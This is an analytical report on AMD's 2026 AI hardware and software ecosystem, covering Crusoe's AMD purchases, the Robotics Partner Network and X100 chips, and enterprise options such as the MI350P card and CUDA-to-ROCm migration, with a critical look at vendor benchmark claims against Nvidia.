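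Crusoe's management software, Command Center, is meant to reduce those hours. It detects a failed server and replaces it with a spare, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI data center builder Crusoe reportedly raising $3B at $30B valuation*. It schedules work through Kubernetes and Slurm, which both run on AMD and Nvidia systems.

### Piracha on sourcing AMD systems

Umair Piracha, who manages Crusoe Cloud's supply chain, told SiliconANGLE in the July series that Crusoe works with AMD "because of the open architecture". He added that Crusoe can "swap compute out" with Supermicro's machines.

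This is a sensible way for a buyer in his position to limit risk. Power connections, cooling pipes and racks can last through several generations of chips. If Crusoe can replace the servers and keep the rest, a disappointing GPU costs it less. Being able to buy from two chip makers should also help it bargain with both while parts are scarce.

His argument applies better to AMD's eight-GPU servers, which a cloud can replace one at a time, than to Helios. A Helios rack works as a single machine, so its owner can't put Nvidia GPUs in half of it.

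Supermicro sponsored the series and also invested in Crusoe's October 2025 round, so Piracha had reason to speak well of the company. SiliconANGLE does not quote him on prices, delivery times or the number of AMD systems Crusoe runs, which would be the best evidence of how well the arrangement works.

### AMD's share of Crusoe's business

AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts, so 13,000 of them would draw about 18 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the cooling might bring the total to 30 megawatts. An installation this size is tiny for Crusoe but big for TensorWave, whose training cluster has 8,192 GPUs.

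| Site | Capacity | Built for | Chips | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first campus | 1,200 MW | Oracle, which serves OpenAI | Nvidia GB200 in the first buildings | Two of eight buildings running in June 2026 |
| Abilene, second campus | 900 MW | Microsoft | Nvidia Rubin, according to Epoch AI | First building due in 2027 |
| Childress | 1,000 MW | An unnamed hyperscaler | Not announced | Construction due to start in the third quarter of 2026 |
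| Ohio | About 30 MW, if all 13,000 GPUs are there | Crusoe Cloud | AMD MI355X | Installation under way in February 2026 |

Crusoe had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts in June 2026, and Lochmiller said in September that the figure was above six. The AMD chips would account for about 0.6% of the June total. Crusoe also advertises a development pipeline of more than 40 gigawatts, but that includes sites without a signed tenant. Plans can also change late. Crusoe paused a 1.8-gigawatt project in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at its customer's request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026).

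Most of those gigawatts are in buildings for other companies, so it is fairer to compare Crusoe's known AMD purchase with the rest of Crusoe Cloud. The purchase is small there too. MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation* cites a Bloomberg report of a five-year cloud contract worth about $13 billion with the trading firm Jane Street. That averages $2.6 billion a year from one customer, over six times what Crusoe planned to spend on AMD chips in total.

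Nvidia is also closer to Crusoe than AMD is, and Nvidia invested in Crusoe's last two funding rounds. Crusoe's newsroom lists 12 announcements for the first half of 2026. One is about a wider collaboration with Nvidia, and none mentions AMD in its title.

Crusoe had announced no Helios order by early December 2026, and AMD's launch release doesn't list it as an adopter. Crusoe may still house Helios racks as a landlord. Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and Meta have all chosen Helios, and all four use or have reportedly signed up for data centres that Crusoe builds. One building on the Microsoft campus could power about 1,370 Helios racks if Microsoft installed them there instead of Nvidia's.

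## The AMD Robotics Partner Network

AMD opened its Robotics Partner Network on 23 July 2026, at the Advancing AI conference. The network is for companies that work on physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, mainly in robots and industrial machines. These machines use much smaller computers than the racks at TensorWave or Crusoe. A robot has to carry its main computer, often on battery power, and AMD's newest chip for the job draws at most 120 watts.

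Even a simple warehouse robot combines products from many companies. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, may come from one supplier and its cameras from another. A third company trains the model that recognises pallets, a fourth writes the steering software, and a fifth sells the simulator engineers use for testing. Products that work well alone can still fail together. If a camera driver delivers images 50 milliseconds late, a robot moving at two metres per second will be 10 centimetres ahead of where its software assumes it is, and the robot's maker has to work out which supplier is at fault.

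When AMD (2026) announced the network, Amey Deosthali, a senior director in its embedded division, complained of "disconnected vendors with little validation between them". AMD wants these vendors to test their products on the same AMD computers and open software. This could save a lot of work, since testing every pair of products from 24 suppliers would take 276 tests, while testing each product on a common platform would take 24. But two products that work on AMD's platform can conflict with each other, so a robot maker still needs to run its own tests.

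### Who can join, and who has

Membership is free and has four tiers: Registered, Silver, Gold and Platinum. A company can often join the lowest tier within days. Members move up by publishing products they have validated on AMD hardware. According to AMD's programme page, they also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and every tier above Registered requires a sponsor at AMD, so AMD's staff have a say in who advances.

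Registered members get training material and support forums. Higher tiers add help from AMD's engineers, priority access to simulation resources and joint marketing. Some original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build hardware for other companies' products, can also get marketing funds. AMD can afford to charge nothing because it earns money when robots ship with its chips.

By 30 July the directory listed 24 companies, according to Nota AI (2026), a South Korean member. Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC* (2026) put the number at 30, possibly because some companies had joined but were not yet listed. The sensor makers include Analog Devices, SICK and Voyant Photonics. Burke names World Wide Technology, Bosch's Rexroth division, MulticoreWare and Makarena as integrators, which combine parts from different suppliers into a working system.

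Industry bodies have joined too, including the Digital Twin Consortium, which promotes digital twins, detailed virtual copies of machines or buildings. Its announcement, *DTC Joins the AMD Robotics Partner Network*, describes the network in the same words as a press release from Nota AI (2026) and has the word "DATE" where the date should be. Both members evidently worked from a template, so the releases are weak evidence of what either expects to do.

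Nota AI specializes in fitting AI models to small computers. In May it demonstrated a robot arm running SmolVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Nota AI rewrote only the part that generates the movements, cutting that part's time from 218 milliseconds to 31 and the total from 505 to 310. The arm's success rate changed by no more than one percentage point. But the demonstration ran on a Qualcomm board, and Nota AI has so far only announced plans for AMD's chips.

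### What "validated" means

A validated product has passed agreed compatibility and performance tests on a specific AMD configuration, and has documentation good enough for AMD and the partner to support it. The tests can cover whether a board starts up correctly, stays within its heat and power limits, and works with the usual robotics software. AMD does not specify the scores needed to pass, so buyers would need to ask for the results.

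A robot maker that chooses a validated computing board can expect it to run a stated version of the software, and knows whom to call if it doesn't. If AMD later updates that software, the partner is responsible for retesting the board. Partners also remain responsible for their own drivers and for how the finished application behaves.

AMD does not certify whole robots, so a company selling a robot arm still has to show regulators that the arm will stop before it hits someone, even if all its parts are validated. The label should therefore help most when engineers are choosing parts at the start of a project, and much less when they seek approval for the finished machine. For some products, AMD requires a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program, which lets customers quickly check whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them.

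### The X100, Kria AI and the software

The main chip line for the network's robots is the Ryzen AI Embedded X100. Each chip combines a CPU, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power circuit for running AI models. *AMD's new X100 chip lineup puts embedded Ryzen AI 'Strix Halo' chips*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the line as a version of a chip AMD already sells for personal computers, adapted for years of continuous use. The top model, the X199, has 16 CPU cores and 40 GPU compute units. The X188 and X168 have 12 and 8 CPU cores, and 32 compute units each. The chips support up to 128 gigabytes of memory, and customers can set the power limit from 45 to 120 watts.

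All three processors share that memory. The GPU can analyse a camera image and the CPU can plan a movement from the result without copying the data between separate memories, which would take time and power. Nvidia's Jetson robot computers share memory in a similar way, so this is an advantage mainly over designs with separate chips.

AMD sells the X100 to robot makers as part of Kria AI (AMD, 2026). A Kria AI module is a 12-centimetre-square board that holds the chip and the parts it needs to run. The module plugs into a carrier card, which has connections for cameras, other sensors and industrial networks. The card also has an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. FPGAs respond after a predictable delay, which makes them suitable for working with sensors and motors. The Kria AI Robotics Developer Platform combines the module and the card in one box with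 software and example designs.

A complicated robot may need several other AMD chips. ZeR0 (2026) explains in *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了* that in a humanoid, AMD would put Kria AI in the "brain", a Versal chip in the "spine" to move data, Zynq chips at the joints and Spartan FPGAs next to the sensors. AMD got these product lines by buying Xilinx. It has supplied such chips for industrial and surgical robots for more than 20 years, but it is new to supplying the robot's main computer.

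Most of the network's tools rely on ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, an open framework that lets the separate programs in a robot exchange messages in agreed formats. For example, a mapping program can read the measurements that a lidar driver publishes, whichever company made the lidar. ROCm runs the heavy calculations on the GPU, as it does in AMD's data centre products. AMD's Robotics Software Suite adds tuned ROS 2 libraries, tools for AI models and simulation, and sample applications.

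Some of this already works on the same silicon as the X100. Macenski, in *[Nav2] AMD Strix Halo Based SAM3 Semantic Navigation*, describes a robot that uses a vision model to tell pavements from grass and spot small obstacles. The model runs on the robot's own GPU five to ten times a second, and the ROS 2 navigation software plans a route from the results. Macenski's company, Open Navigation, published the code.

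### From a demonstration to a moving arm

In imitation learning, a robot learns from examples instead of hand-written rules. *Edge-to-Cloud Robotics with AMD ROCm* (2026) describes how He, Shan and Zhou built a full imitation learning cycle from AMD hardware and LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the AI company Hugging Face.

A person first guides a robot arm through a task many times, such as putting a cup on a shelf, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The developer then uses a GPU in a data centre to train a model on the recordings, so that when given one of the images, it predicts the movement the person made next. According to AMD's *Hack. Build. Move*, teams at an AMD hackathon trained their models on rented MI300X GPUs, then ran them on laptops with Ryzen AI chips to control small SO-101 robot arms.

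Developers normally test the model in a simulator before running it on an expensive robot. They can change the lighting, the friction or the position of the cup thousands of times, and collisions don't damage the robot. Simulation is the least finished part of AMD's offer. The network has simulation partners, but AMD lists training environments and digital twins as "coming soon".

On the robot, the model processes the latest images several times a second and outputs a short series of movements. The motor controller turns those movements into motor commands thousands of times a second and corrects for friction or an unexpectedly heavy cup. If the arm keeps failing at a task, the operator records more examples of that task and retrains the model.

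None of this needs Helios, and AMD's announcement of the network does not mention it. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, which take up 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 0.2% of the memory on one of the rack's 72 GPUs. Training needs several times more memory, but a single GPU would still be enough. A company training a general-purpose robot model on vast amounts of video could use a Helios rack or any other large cluster. The practical link between the two launches is ROCm, but it is a weak one because the GPUs in Helios and the X100 differ in design, and code tuned for one may run slowly on the other.

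### Who measured what

AMD's footnotes identify most of the organisations behind its robotics figures. Foundation, which makes humanoid robots, supplied its own.

| Claim | Who produced it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 control decisions a second | AMD doesn't name the tester | Bosch Rexroth's controller on the X100's CPU |
| Model responses in under 100 milliseconds | embedL | A VLA model, Pi0.5, on the GPU |
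| Up to 3.4 times better real-time reliability than Nvidia's Jetson T5000 | Open Navigation, paid by AMD | Simulated forklift on a mini PC |
| Up to 2.3 times as many AI agents as the T5000 | mimik, paid by AMD | Calculation covering 455 workflows |
| 75% of CUDA code kept when moving to AMD | AMD | 15 sample programs |
| 2.5 times faster CPU inference and 3 times faster training than Nvidia | Foundation | Not published |

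The first figure means that one pass of the control loop takes 125 microseconds. In that time, the controller reads the joint positions, compares them with the plan and sends new motor commands. This is fast enough for demanding machinery, but AMD doesn't give the longest delay over many hours. A robot maker would also want to know that, since one late command can jolt an arm.

The controller could make 800 such passes while waiting 100 milliseconds for the model. AMD claims the X100 delivers both speeds simultaneously, but its footnote describes two separate tests on different processors within the chip and doesn't mention running them together. A simultaneous test matters because the CPU and GPU compete for the same memory and power.

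Open Navigation's benchmark does run everything together, and it is the best evidence in the table. The simulated forklift moves pallets around a warehouse of about 17,000 square metres. It processes nine streams of sensor data while finding its position, planning its route and steering. AMD's *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (2026) explains that the same computer also runs Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model that analyses the scene and warns of hazards.

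The forklift has to keep steering while that model generates an answer. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 15.5 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all of it for every token. The X100's memory delivers at most 273 gigabytes per second, which limits the model to about 18 tokens per second. A 100-token answer would take nearly six seconds, and a forklift moving at two metres per second travels about 11 metres in that time. The benchmark therefore counts how often the steering loop misses its deadlines while the model is running.

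Over ten missions, Nvidia's computer missed up to 3.4 times as many deadlines as AMD's, and AMD's had up to 1.6 times as much spare CPU capacity. AMD publishes the ratio for missed deadlines but not the underlying rates. Missing 3.4% of deadlines instead of 1% would matter a great deal, but many robot makers wouldn't notice the difference between 0.034% and 0.01%.

Open Navigation tested AMD's hardware using a GMKtec mini PC rather than an X100 board. The PC had the closely related Ryzen AI Max+ 395, set to the X199's specifications at 120 watts, the top of the chip's range. Tom's Hardware warned that heat and power limits would heavily influence the results. A mini PC on a desk can cool itself much better than a sealed box inside a robot, and a robot that runs the chip at 45 watts to save its battery will get less performance. Nvidia's computer was also a developer kit with its own cooling,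 so the test may be fair to both companies but still not predict how either chip will perform in a finished robot.

AMD paid for the benchmark, but anyone can repeat it. Macenski, in *[Nav2] Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release*, published the code and invited other teams to submit results from their own machines. Nvidia can tune its entry if it thinks the comparison is unfair. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, treats the figures as results for one workload, not a general ranking, which seems right. Nvidia's hardware might do better in a robot that uses most of its computing power for large AI models and little for navigation.

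The other two AMD figures are weaker. The number of agents comes from mimik's calculation of how many workflows would fit into each chip's spare capacity, and mimik sells the software that would run them. The CUDA figure covers 15 programs averaging about 80 lines each. AMD measured how much of the original code survived the conversion, but Tom's Hardware reported this as a share of the effort. The two measures differ because a single changed line can take a programmer days to get right.

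### Foundation's humanoid robots

Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, builds humanoid robots for factories and the military. It announced on 23 July that its next model, the Phantom MK-2, would use AMD's X100. Neither company disclosed the value of the deal, Jain reported for Reuters. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. His family's stakes in defence companies have raised concerns about conflicts of interest, since Foundation has Pentagon contracts.

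The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026) reports that AMD's FPGAs coordinate the robot's hands, which have 23 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving. The chips combine those movements with touch-sensor signals in a single control loop. FPGAs suit this task because a hand has to adjust its grip almost immediately when an object starts to slip or crumple.

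Foundation's comparison with Nvidia is much harder to assess. Fierce Sensors reported that Foundation's chief executive claimed 2.5 times faster CPU inference, three times faster training and equal model quality. The Next Web found no published benchmarks, method or list of the Nvidia parts involved. Its report also left out the word "CPU", which makes the claim sound broader than it is. Robots with Nvidia computers normally run their AI models on the GPU, so a faster CPU wouldn't necessarily make an AMD robot respond sooner. The training figure presumably concerns data centre GPUs, since developers rarely train large models on the robot itself.

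Foundation says its first-generation robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025 and that customers have signed contracts worth $100 million a year. It charges $100,000 a year for an industrial robot, so those contracts would cover about 1,000 robots. Foundation planned to open a factory in October 2026 that could make 5,000 robots a year. If each robot used one X100, AMD would sell Foundation at most 5,000 chips a year, slightly fewer than the number of GPUs in 70 Helios racks. The deal is useful to AMD mainly as a demanding test of its hardware and an example to show other robot makers.

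### AMD and Nvidia in robotics

AMD's platform is more open than Nvidia's, but by less than AMD suggests when it markets the platform as the open alternative. ROS 2 runs on both, as Open Navigation's benchmark shows, and NVIDIA (2026) describes Isaac Lab, which trains robots in simulation, as open source. Beneath these tools, AMD's ROCm is open software and Nvidia's CUDA is not, so a robot maker can inspect and change more of AMD's code.

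AMD's hardware is also more open than Nvidia's, because several companies can build modules around AMD's chip, while only Nvidia makes Jetson modules. One, congatec, introduced an X100 module on the day of the conference, according to Power Systems Design's *High-Performance Module for Physical AI Applications at the Rugged Edge* (2026). Like Kria AI, the module follows COM-HPC, an industry standard for plug-in computer boards that makers of Intel-based modules also use. A robot maker that designs its own carrier card around this standard can later switch suppliers with less redesign, though it may have to leave room for a larger board.

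The X199 and Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which contains the T5000, have similar specifications. Both support 128 gigabytes of memory at about 273 gigabytes per second. The X199 has 16 CPU cores and the T5000 has 14. Thor's power limit is 130 watts. AMD claims up to three times the T5000's peak speed at FP32, a 32-bit format that suits signal processing. But AI models on robots mostly use smaller formats, and The Robot Report gives Thor's peak at FP4 as 2,070 trillion operations per second. AMD rates the X100's NPU at 50 trillion. That figure excludes the X100's GPU and isn't for FP4, but Nvidia probably still has a large lead in raw AI computing.

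AMD also promises ten years of continuous operation, while Nvidia specifies five. This would matter to a factory that expects to keep a robot for a decade. AMD's temperature comparison is less helpful because it compares AMD's limit of 105°C inside the chip with Nvidia's limit of 80°C at the metal plate that carries heat away. The inside of a working chip is always hotter than the plate, so the difference between the two products is smaller than 25 degrees.

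Nvidia's product is more mature. Nvidia launched Thor in August 2025, more than a year before AMD planned to have the X100 in production, and developers already had years of experience with Nvidia's tools from earlier Jetsons. In an article on a later round of Nvidia announcements, Demaitre of *The Robot Report* listed 22 additional Jetson partners, almost as many companies as AMD has in its whole directory.

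Robot makers also use Nvidia's products for more than the robot's onboard computer. A company called Humanoid trains its models on Nvidia hardware, tests them in Nvidia's Isaac Sim and used the simulator to choose its motors and joints, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Deploys NVIDIA Technologies to Power Advanced Humanoid Robots* (2026). It designed its first prototypes in seven months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. A company that works this way would have to replace several tools to leave Nvidia, and AMD's simulation offering isn't ready to replace them.

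Fierce Sensors lists ABB and Universal Robots, two well-known robotics companies, among AMD's collaborators, but doesn't specify whether they will use the X100 or AMD's older chips. Price could attract other companies. One reply to Macenski's post claimed that Nvidia had just raised Jetson prices by 50% to 100%, and two people asked what AMD's kit would cost. AMD didn't give a price in its launch announcement.

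### What was available by December 2026

AMD began sending X100 samples to customers in June 2026 and planned to start volume production in the fourth quarter. It expected ODMs to start selling Kria AI modules that same quarter. According to AMD, some early customers already had the Developer Platform in July, and general availability was due by the end of the year. Fierce Sensors reported that early access would come in the fourth quarter, apparently confusing it with general availability.

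As of early December, AMD does not appear to have announced general sale of any of these products, and it had less than four weeks left to meet its schedule. Foundation's October factory date fell at the very start of the X100's production window, so its first MK-2 robots may have to use sample chips.

Companies that want to start sooner can use a mini PC like the one in Open Navigation's test, which has nearly the same processor. They can develop their ROS 2 software on it, run the forklift benchmark and compare the results with a Jetson's. It lacks the FPGA and the industrial connections of the Kria AI card, so work on motors and specialised sensors would have to wait for AMD's own hardware.

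## What the AMD ecosystem offers enterprises

Most of the companies that have chosen Helios build AI models or rent out computers. A bank, hospital or manufacturer that wants to run AI on its own data usually has a server room built for ordinary business computers. Most such rooms can't supply enough power for Helios, regardless of its price or software.

### Thirty kilowatts per rack

In SiliconANGLE's *GPUs changed the equation of enterprise compute* (May 2026), Suresh Andani, who runs AMD's enterprise AI business, said that about 70% of enterprise data centres support 30 kilowatts per rack or less, and about half support less than 15. He gave no source for these figures. AMD had sponsored the interview, and he was promoting a product designed for data centres with these power limits.

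A Helios rack draws up to 245 kilowatts, eight times the higher figure. Even with liquid cooling, about 25 kilowatts of heat still escapes into the room, by AMD's figures. In Schneider Electric's reference design for Helios, liquid removes up to 84% of the heat, according to ABI Research (2026), which would leave about 39 kilowatts from a 246-kilowatt rack. The leftover heat from one Helios rack could therefore exceed the total heat many enterprise rooms can handle per rack.

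Enterprises that want Helios can rent it through the cloud. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure cloud as AMD's route to enterprises that can't install the racks themselves. Microsoft plans to use Helios for both customers' applications and its own AI services, and Oracle, Vultr and Cirrascale have also chosen the system. It is unclear how much of Azure's Helios capacity ordinary customers will get. In SemiAnalysis's *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) expect OpenAI to be the main user of Azure's Helios racks.

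A company can also put its own rack with a colocation provider, which rents out space, power and cooling. Some of these providers can handle very dense racks. The closest public example is in France, where the national supercomputing agency GENCI plans to have one Helios rack at the CINES computing centre in Montpellier by the end of 2026. GENCI expects it to be the first in Europe (*Paving the path to Alice Recoque*, 2026). AMD is providing the system, though, so the example doesn't show what a paying customer would face.

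Such a customer might wait a while. AMD described Helios as in production in July 2026, but ABI Research put mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Shan and colleagues reported that problems with the cabling at the back of the rack had slowed early production. The customer would also need enough work to keep 72 GPUs busy, which few companies outside the AI industry have.

### A card for the servers a company already has

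For everyone else, AMD offers the MI350P, a GPU on a card that fits into a standard air-cooled server. AMD (2026) introduced it in May as an alternative to rebuilding a data centre or using the cloud, with its privacy concerns and unpredictable bills.

The card has half the compute units and memory of an MI350X, one of AMD's larger GPUs from the same generation. ServeTheHome lists 128 compute units and 144 gigabytes of HBM. The card draws 600 watts, or 450 in a lower-power setting. A server can hold eight cards, which would draw 4.8 kilowatts at full power. With CPUs, memory and fans, the server might need about 7 kilowatts, so a 15-kilowatt rack could hold two servers and a 30-kilowatt rack four.

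Andani said the cards can run models of 150 to 170 billion parameters efficiently. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 75 to 85 gigabytes, so it fits on one card with about 60 gigabytes or more left for the KV cache. At eight bits it would need two cards, and the connection between them is slow. The MI350X has dedicated links to other GPUs, but the MI350P has only PCIe, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the card reads its own memory roughly 60 times faster. An eight-card server is therefore better at running eight copies of a medium-sized model than one very large model.

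AMD has published the speeds it expects the card to deliver as well as its theoretical peaks, which StorageReview welcomed. StorageReview reported expected speeds of 2,299 trillion operations per second at four bits, half the peak, and 1,529 trillion at FP8, an eight-bit format, two-thirds of the peak. Tom's Hardware found that the card's theoretical peak at FP8 is about 40% higher than that of Nvidia's H200 NVL. That would put the Nvidia card's peak at about 1,640 trillion, slightly more than AMD expects its own card to deliver. Nvidia's card will also fall short of its peak, so AMD's lead in real use could be smaller or larger than 40%.

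### "Up to 4.2x"

In its July launch release, AMD claimed that the MI350P delivers up to 4.2 times more tokens per second per dollar than "the competition". AMD explained the claim in a footnote but did not make clear which Nvidia card it meant.

AMD ran the test itself, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at FP8. Each request had 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, and AMD tested nine load levels, from 1 to 512 simultaneous requests. AMD names the H200 NVL as the competing card, but the only Nvidia price and hardware description in the footnote are for a server with a different card, the RTX PRO 6000. AMD may have merged two comparisons into one note.

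AMD also used a manufacturer's public list price of $265,928 for the RTX PRO 6000 server but its own internal estimate of $327,238 for the MI350P server. If the 4.2-times lead is over the RTX PRO 6000, the MI350P server must have produced about 5.2 times as many tokens, because it costs 23% more.

That is possible under heavy load. The model takes up 70 of the RTX PRO 6000's 96 gigabytes of memory. The remaining 26 would hold the KV caches of about 39 such requests at two bytes per number, while the MI350P has room for about 110. But a lead of 4.2 times over the H200 NVL, which has almost as much memory as the MI350P, would need another explanation, such as a much higher price.

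AMD also reports the peak ratio, which is the highest result across the nine load levels. If the MI350P led by 1.5 times at eight levels and 4.2 times at the ninth, AMD could advertise "up to 4.2x" even though the average would be 1.8x. A company with 20 employees using a chatbot at once needs the ratio at that load, which AMD hasn't published.

SemiAnalysis runs public benchmarks of the same model on the H200 and the MI355X, a much stronger AMD GPU than the MI350P. In its *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI355X*, AMD's chip was 4% cheaper per token when each user received 37 tokens per second, and Nvidia's was 12% cheaper at 61. Its *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, which assumes the costs of a very large buyer, found that the H200 produced 65% more tokens per dollar at both speeds quoted. These benchmarks don't cover the MI350P, but they make a fourfold lead over any version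 of the H200 look unlikely as a general rule. A buyer would learn more by getting real quotes for both servers and running its own model on each.

### Moving software from CUDA to ROCm

The server's price doesn't include the cost of adapting programs written for Nvidia's chips. In a migration guide, AMD (2026) divides these programs into three groups.

- Programs that use a framework such as PyTorch for all their GPU work need only a ROCm version of the framework. AMD says this is the most common case.
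- Programs that also call a CUDA library need a ROCm equivalent of that library, and the developer has to rebuild the program.
- Programs with their own kernels, small routines written directly for the GPU, need translation. AMD's HIPIFY tools do much of it by renaming commands. For instance, "cudaMalloc", which reserves GPU memory, becomes "hipMalloc".

AMD claims 95% compatibility with CUDA's commands. That is useful, but a program that depends on any of the missing 5% will not work.

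A translated program may also run slowly. The most detailed account comes from Meta, which uses tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs to train the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains one cause of the slowdown. GPUs run threads, or streams of instructions, in groups that move in step. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads and AMD's have 64, so a kernel written around the number 32 may leave part of an AMD chip idle.

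Meta's engineers rewrote kernels, changed the models to use the extra memory and improved the software that picks the best routine for each calculation. Training then ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with the direct translation, and the MI350X averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200. Meta ran the B200 at 750 watts and the MI350X at 1,000 in its air-cooled servers, so this parity would not hold for every installation.

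The paper has nearly 60 authors, all from Meta and AMD. An insurer with three machine learning engineers can't repeat that work, but it can use some of the results because Meta and AMD contributed their improvements to PyTorch, ROCm and Triton, an open tool for writing kernels. The insurer also probably runs a standard language model, which is easier to move than Meta's many irregular models.

AI coding agents have greatly reduced the work of translating CUDA code. At Meta, they compile the translated code, read the error messages and revise it until it builds. They can also write substitutes for CUDA libraries that have no ROCm counterpart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents have "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching". In SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), the analyst Bob O'Donnell thought such tools were wearing down Nvidia's advantage,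 but another analyst, Sarbjeet Johal, replied that AMD can't match 18 years of CUDA libraries in one or two. Meta's experience supports O'Donnell on getting code to run, but making it fast still took a lot of expert work.

### What ROCm.ai automates

AMD is trying to package that expertise in ROCm.ai, a three-part set of tools it announced in July (AMD, 2026) and began shipping with ROCm 10.0.

The ROCm CLI is a command-line tool that installs the software, starts a model and diagnoses faults. AMD Skills gives coding assistants such as Claude, Codex and Cursor instructions for AMD's hardware. One entry in AMD's *Skills catalog* adds a ROCm version to a CUDA project while keeping the CUDA version working, so a company can try AMD and still return to CUDA. Hyperloom measures where a model spends its time, rewrites the slow parts, checks that the answers are still correct and repeats the cycle.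 AMD claims this takes hours instead of weeks.

The tools were still at an early stage when released. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* post describes the CLI as a "tech preview" whose commands may change. It lists Hyperloom as running on the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X GPUs, but doesn't mention the MI350P, whose buyers are the least likely to have a kernel specialist on staff.

AMD says that ROCm.ai makes inference 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7.0 did on the same hardware. According to its footnote, other software changed too. For one of the three models, AMD compared vLLM 0.16 with vLLM 0.22. For another, it switched from SGLang, a similar open-source program, to its own, ATOM. The gain therefore includes months of ordinary progress by other developers, and a company that had kept its software up to date would already have some of it. TBR adds that the new tools can only be as good as the compilers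 and libraries beneath them.

### What users and testers reported in 2026

AMD says PyTorch, Hugging Face's libraries, vLLM and SGLang already run on the MI455X. For the MI350 generation and older GPUs, ROCm 10.0 includes ready-made vLLM packages, so a company serving a common open model may not need to write GPU code.

Shan and colleagues use ROCm daily and report more bugs in it than anyone else. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, but in July 2026 it gave AMD a "great chance" if the company sped up production of Helios and provided enough GPUs for its own programmers and their automated tests.

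Those tests matter to customers because a "gating" test blocks any change that would break a program, so the fault never reaches users. AMD aimed to have at least 90% as many gating tests for vLLM as Nvidia by its July conference, but missed the target after managers moved computers away from the team. Nvidia had tests of its network cards under Kubernetes, which most companies use for inference, but AMD had none. Enterprises are more likely than Meta to notice these gaps because they expect to install an update and keep working.

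AMD has to test its software on both the MI355X and the new MI455X because the two chips have different instruction sets (the basic commands a chip understands). Shan and colleagues reported that nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X had slipped to October.

AMD's GPUs have had mixed results in published benchmarks. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found the older MI300X generally slower than Nvidia's H100 and H200 at training image models, despite equal or better specifications, and training often took up to 15 minutes to start. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, February 2026) summarised SemiAnalysis's tests of the MI355X, which did well with one optimisation at a time but fell far behind Nvidia's B200 when testers combined several, such as four-bit numbers and separate GPUs for prefill.

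Later results from SemiAnalysis varied by model. On Kimi K3, the MI355X with ATOM gave better value than Nvidia's GB300 rack for part of the range. On GLM 5.3, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user. Few office chatbots need that speed, because it is faster than people read, but coding agents can use it.

### The case for several suppliers

AMD and its partners promote openness as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. Steve Berg, who runs AMD's cloud server CPU business, said in SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you may have missed from theCUBE’s coverage* (2026) that enterprises want to run the same software in the cloud and on their own premises, without lock-in. Cirrascale's technology chief told AMD that customers want to match the chip to the job. Enterprises can also gain bargaining power from a second chip maker, as Crusoe does.

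TBR argues that AMD's design lets buyers and suppliers change more of the system than Nvidia's does, from the links between GPUs to the software. In practice, they sometimes have less choice. Shan and colleagues point out that only Broadcom sells a switch fast enough for the links inside Helios, so Helios buyers depend on Broadcom.

Mixing suppliers creates design work, which AMD's partners try to reduce with reference designs. Schneider Electric's covers power, cooling and floor layouts, and includes simulations of heat and electrical load, for both new and existing buildings. ABI Research expects 61% of data centres built in 2026 to use at least one reference design. It advises operators to ask for the design documents rather than rely on the marketing.

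DriveNets has published a reference design for clusters of MI350-series GPUs, with step-by-step instructions for setting up the servers, network and software. On MI355X clusters, DriveNets (2026) claims about 5% higher throughput and a 10 to 15% shorter wait for the first token than publicly available results. Differences this small are hard to confirm by comparison with other people's systems, and AMD is an investor in DriveNets. The two companies' joint laboratory is more useful to buyers because they can test their own workloads there.

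Lisa Su told Burke that system integrators, which build these designs for customers, are "a big piece" of making AMD's products easy for enterprises to deploy. Chris Bogan of Mark III Systems, an integrator in Houston, said customers were asking for help choosing components for their workloads. For a company without an infrastructure team, the integrator's experience with ROCm may matter more than the brand of the server.

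### Who fixes a fault between two products?

If a company's chatbot slows down every afternoon, the cause could be the storage, the network card, a ROCm library, vLLM or the application, and the company may have to find out which.

In Dell's *When the AI Factory Is a Franken-Stack*, Jon Hyde argues that when several vendors share a system, the customer ends up directing support tickets and isolating faults. He calls this burden the "escalation tax". He writes that Dell integrates the computers, network, storage and cooling before the rack ships and takes responsibility for all of them.

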